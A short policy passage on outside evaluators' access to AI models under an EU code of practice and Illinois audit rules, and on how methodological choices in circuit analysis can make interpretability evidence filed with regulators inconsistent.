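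A separate EU code of practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match each to a phrase in the code: text access with minimal information to "best practice", partial internal access to "the state of the art", and full internal access to "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a company could meet the code's ordinary standard without allowing any patching experiments. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. These audits check compliance and may not involve examining a model's activations.

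Regulators who receive evidence about a model's internals will have to decide how much to rely on it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in how researchers find a circuit and traces the effects through to a statement for a regulator. It reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, although each choice was defensible. A company could therefore file an accurate report of one analysis that another reasonable analysis would contradict. To check for this, the regulator would have to repeat the work with different choices, which would require the same access to activations as the company has.
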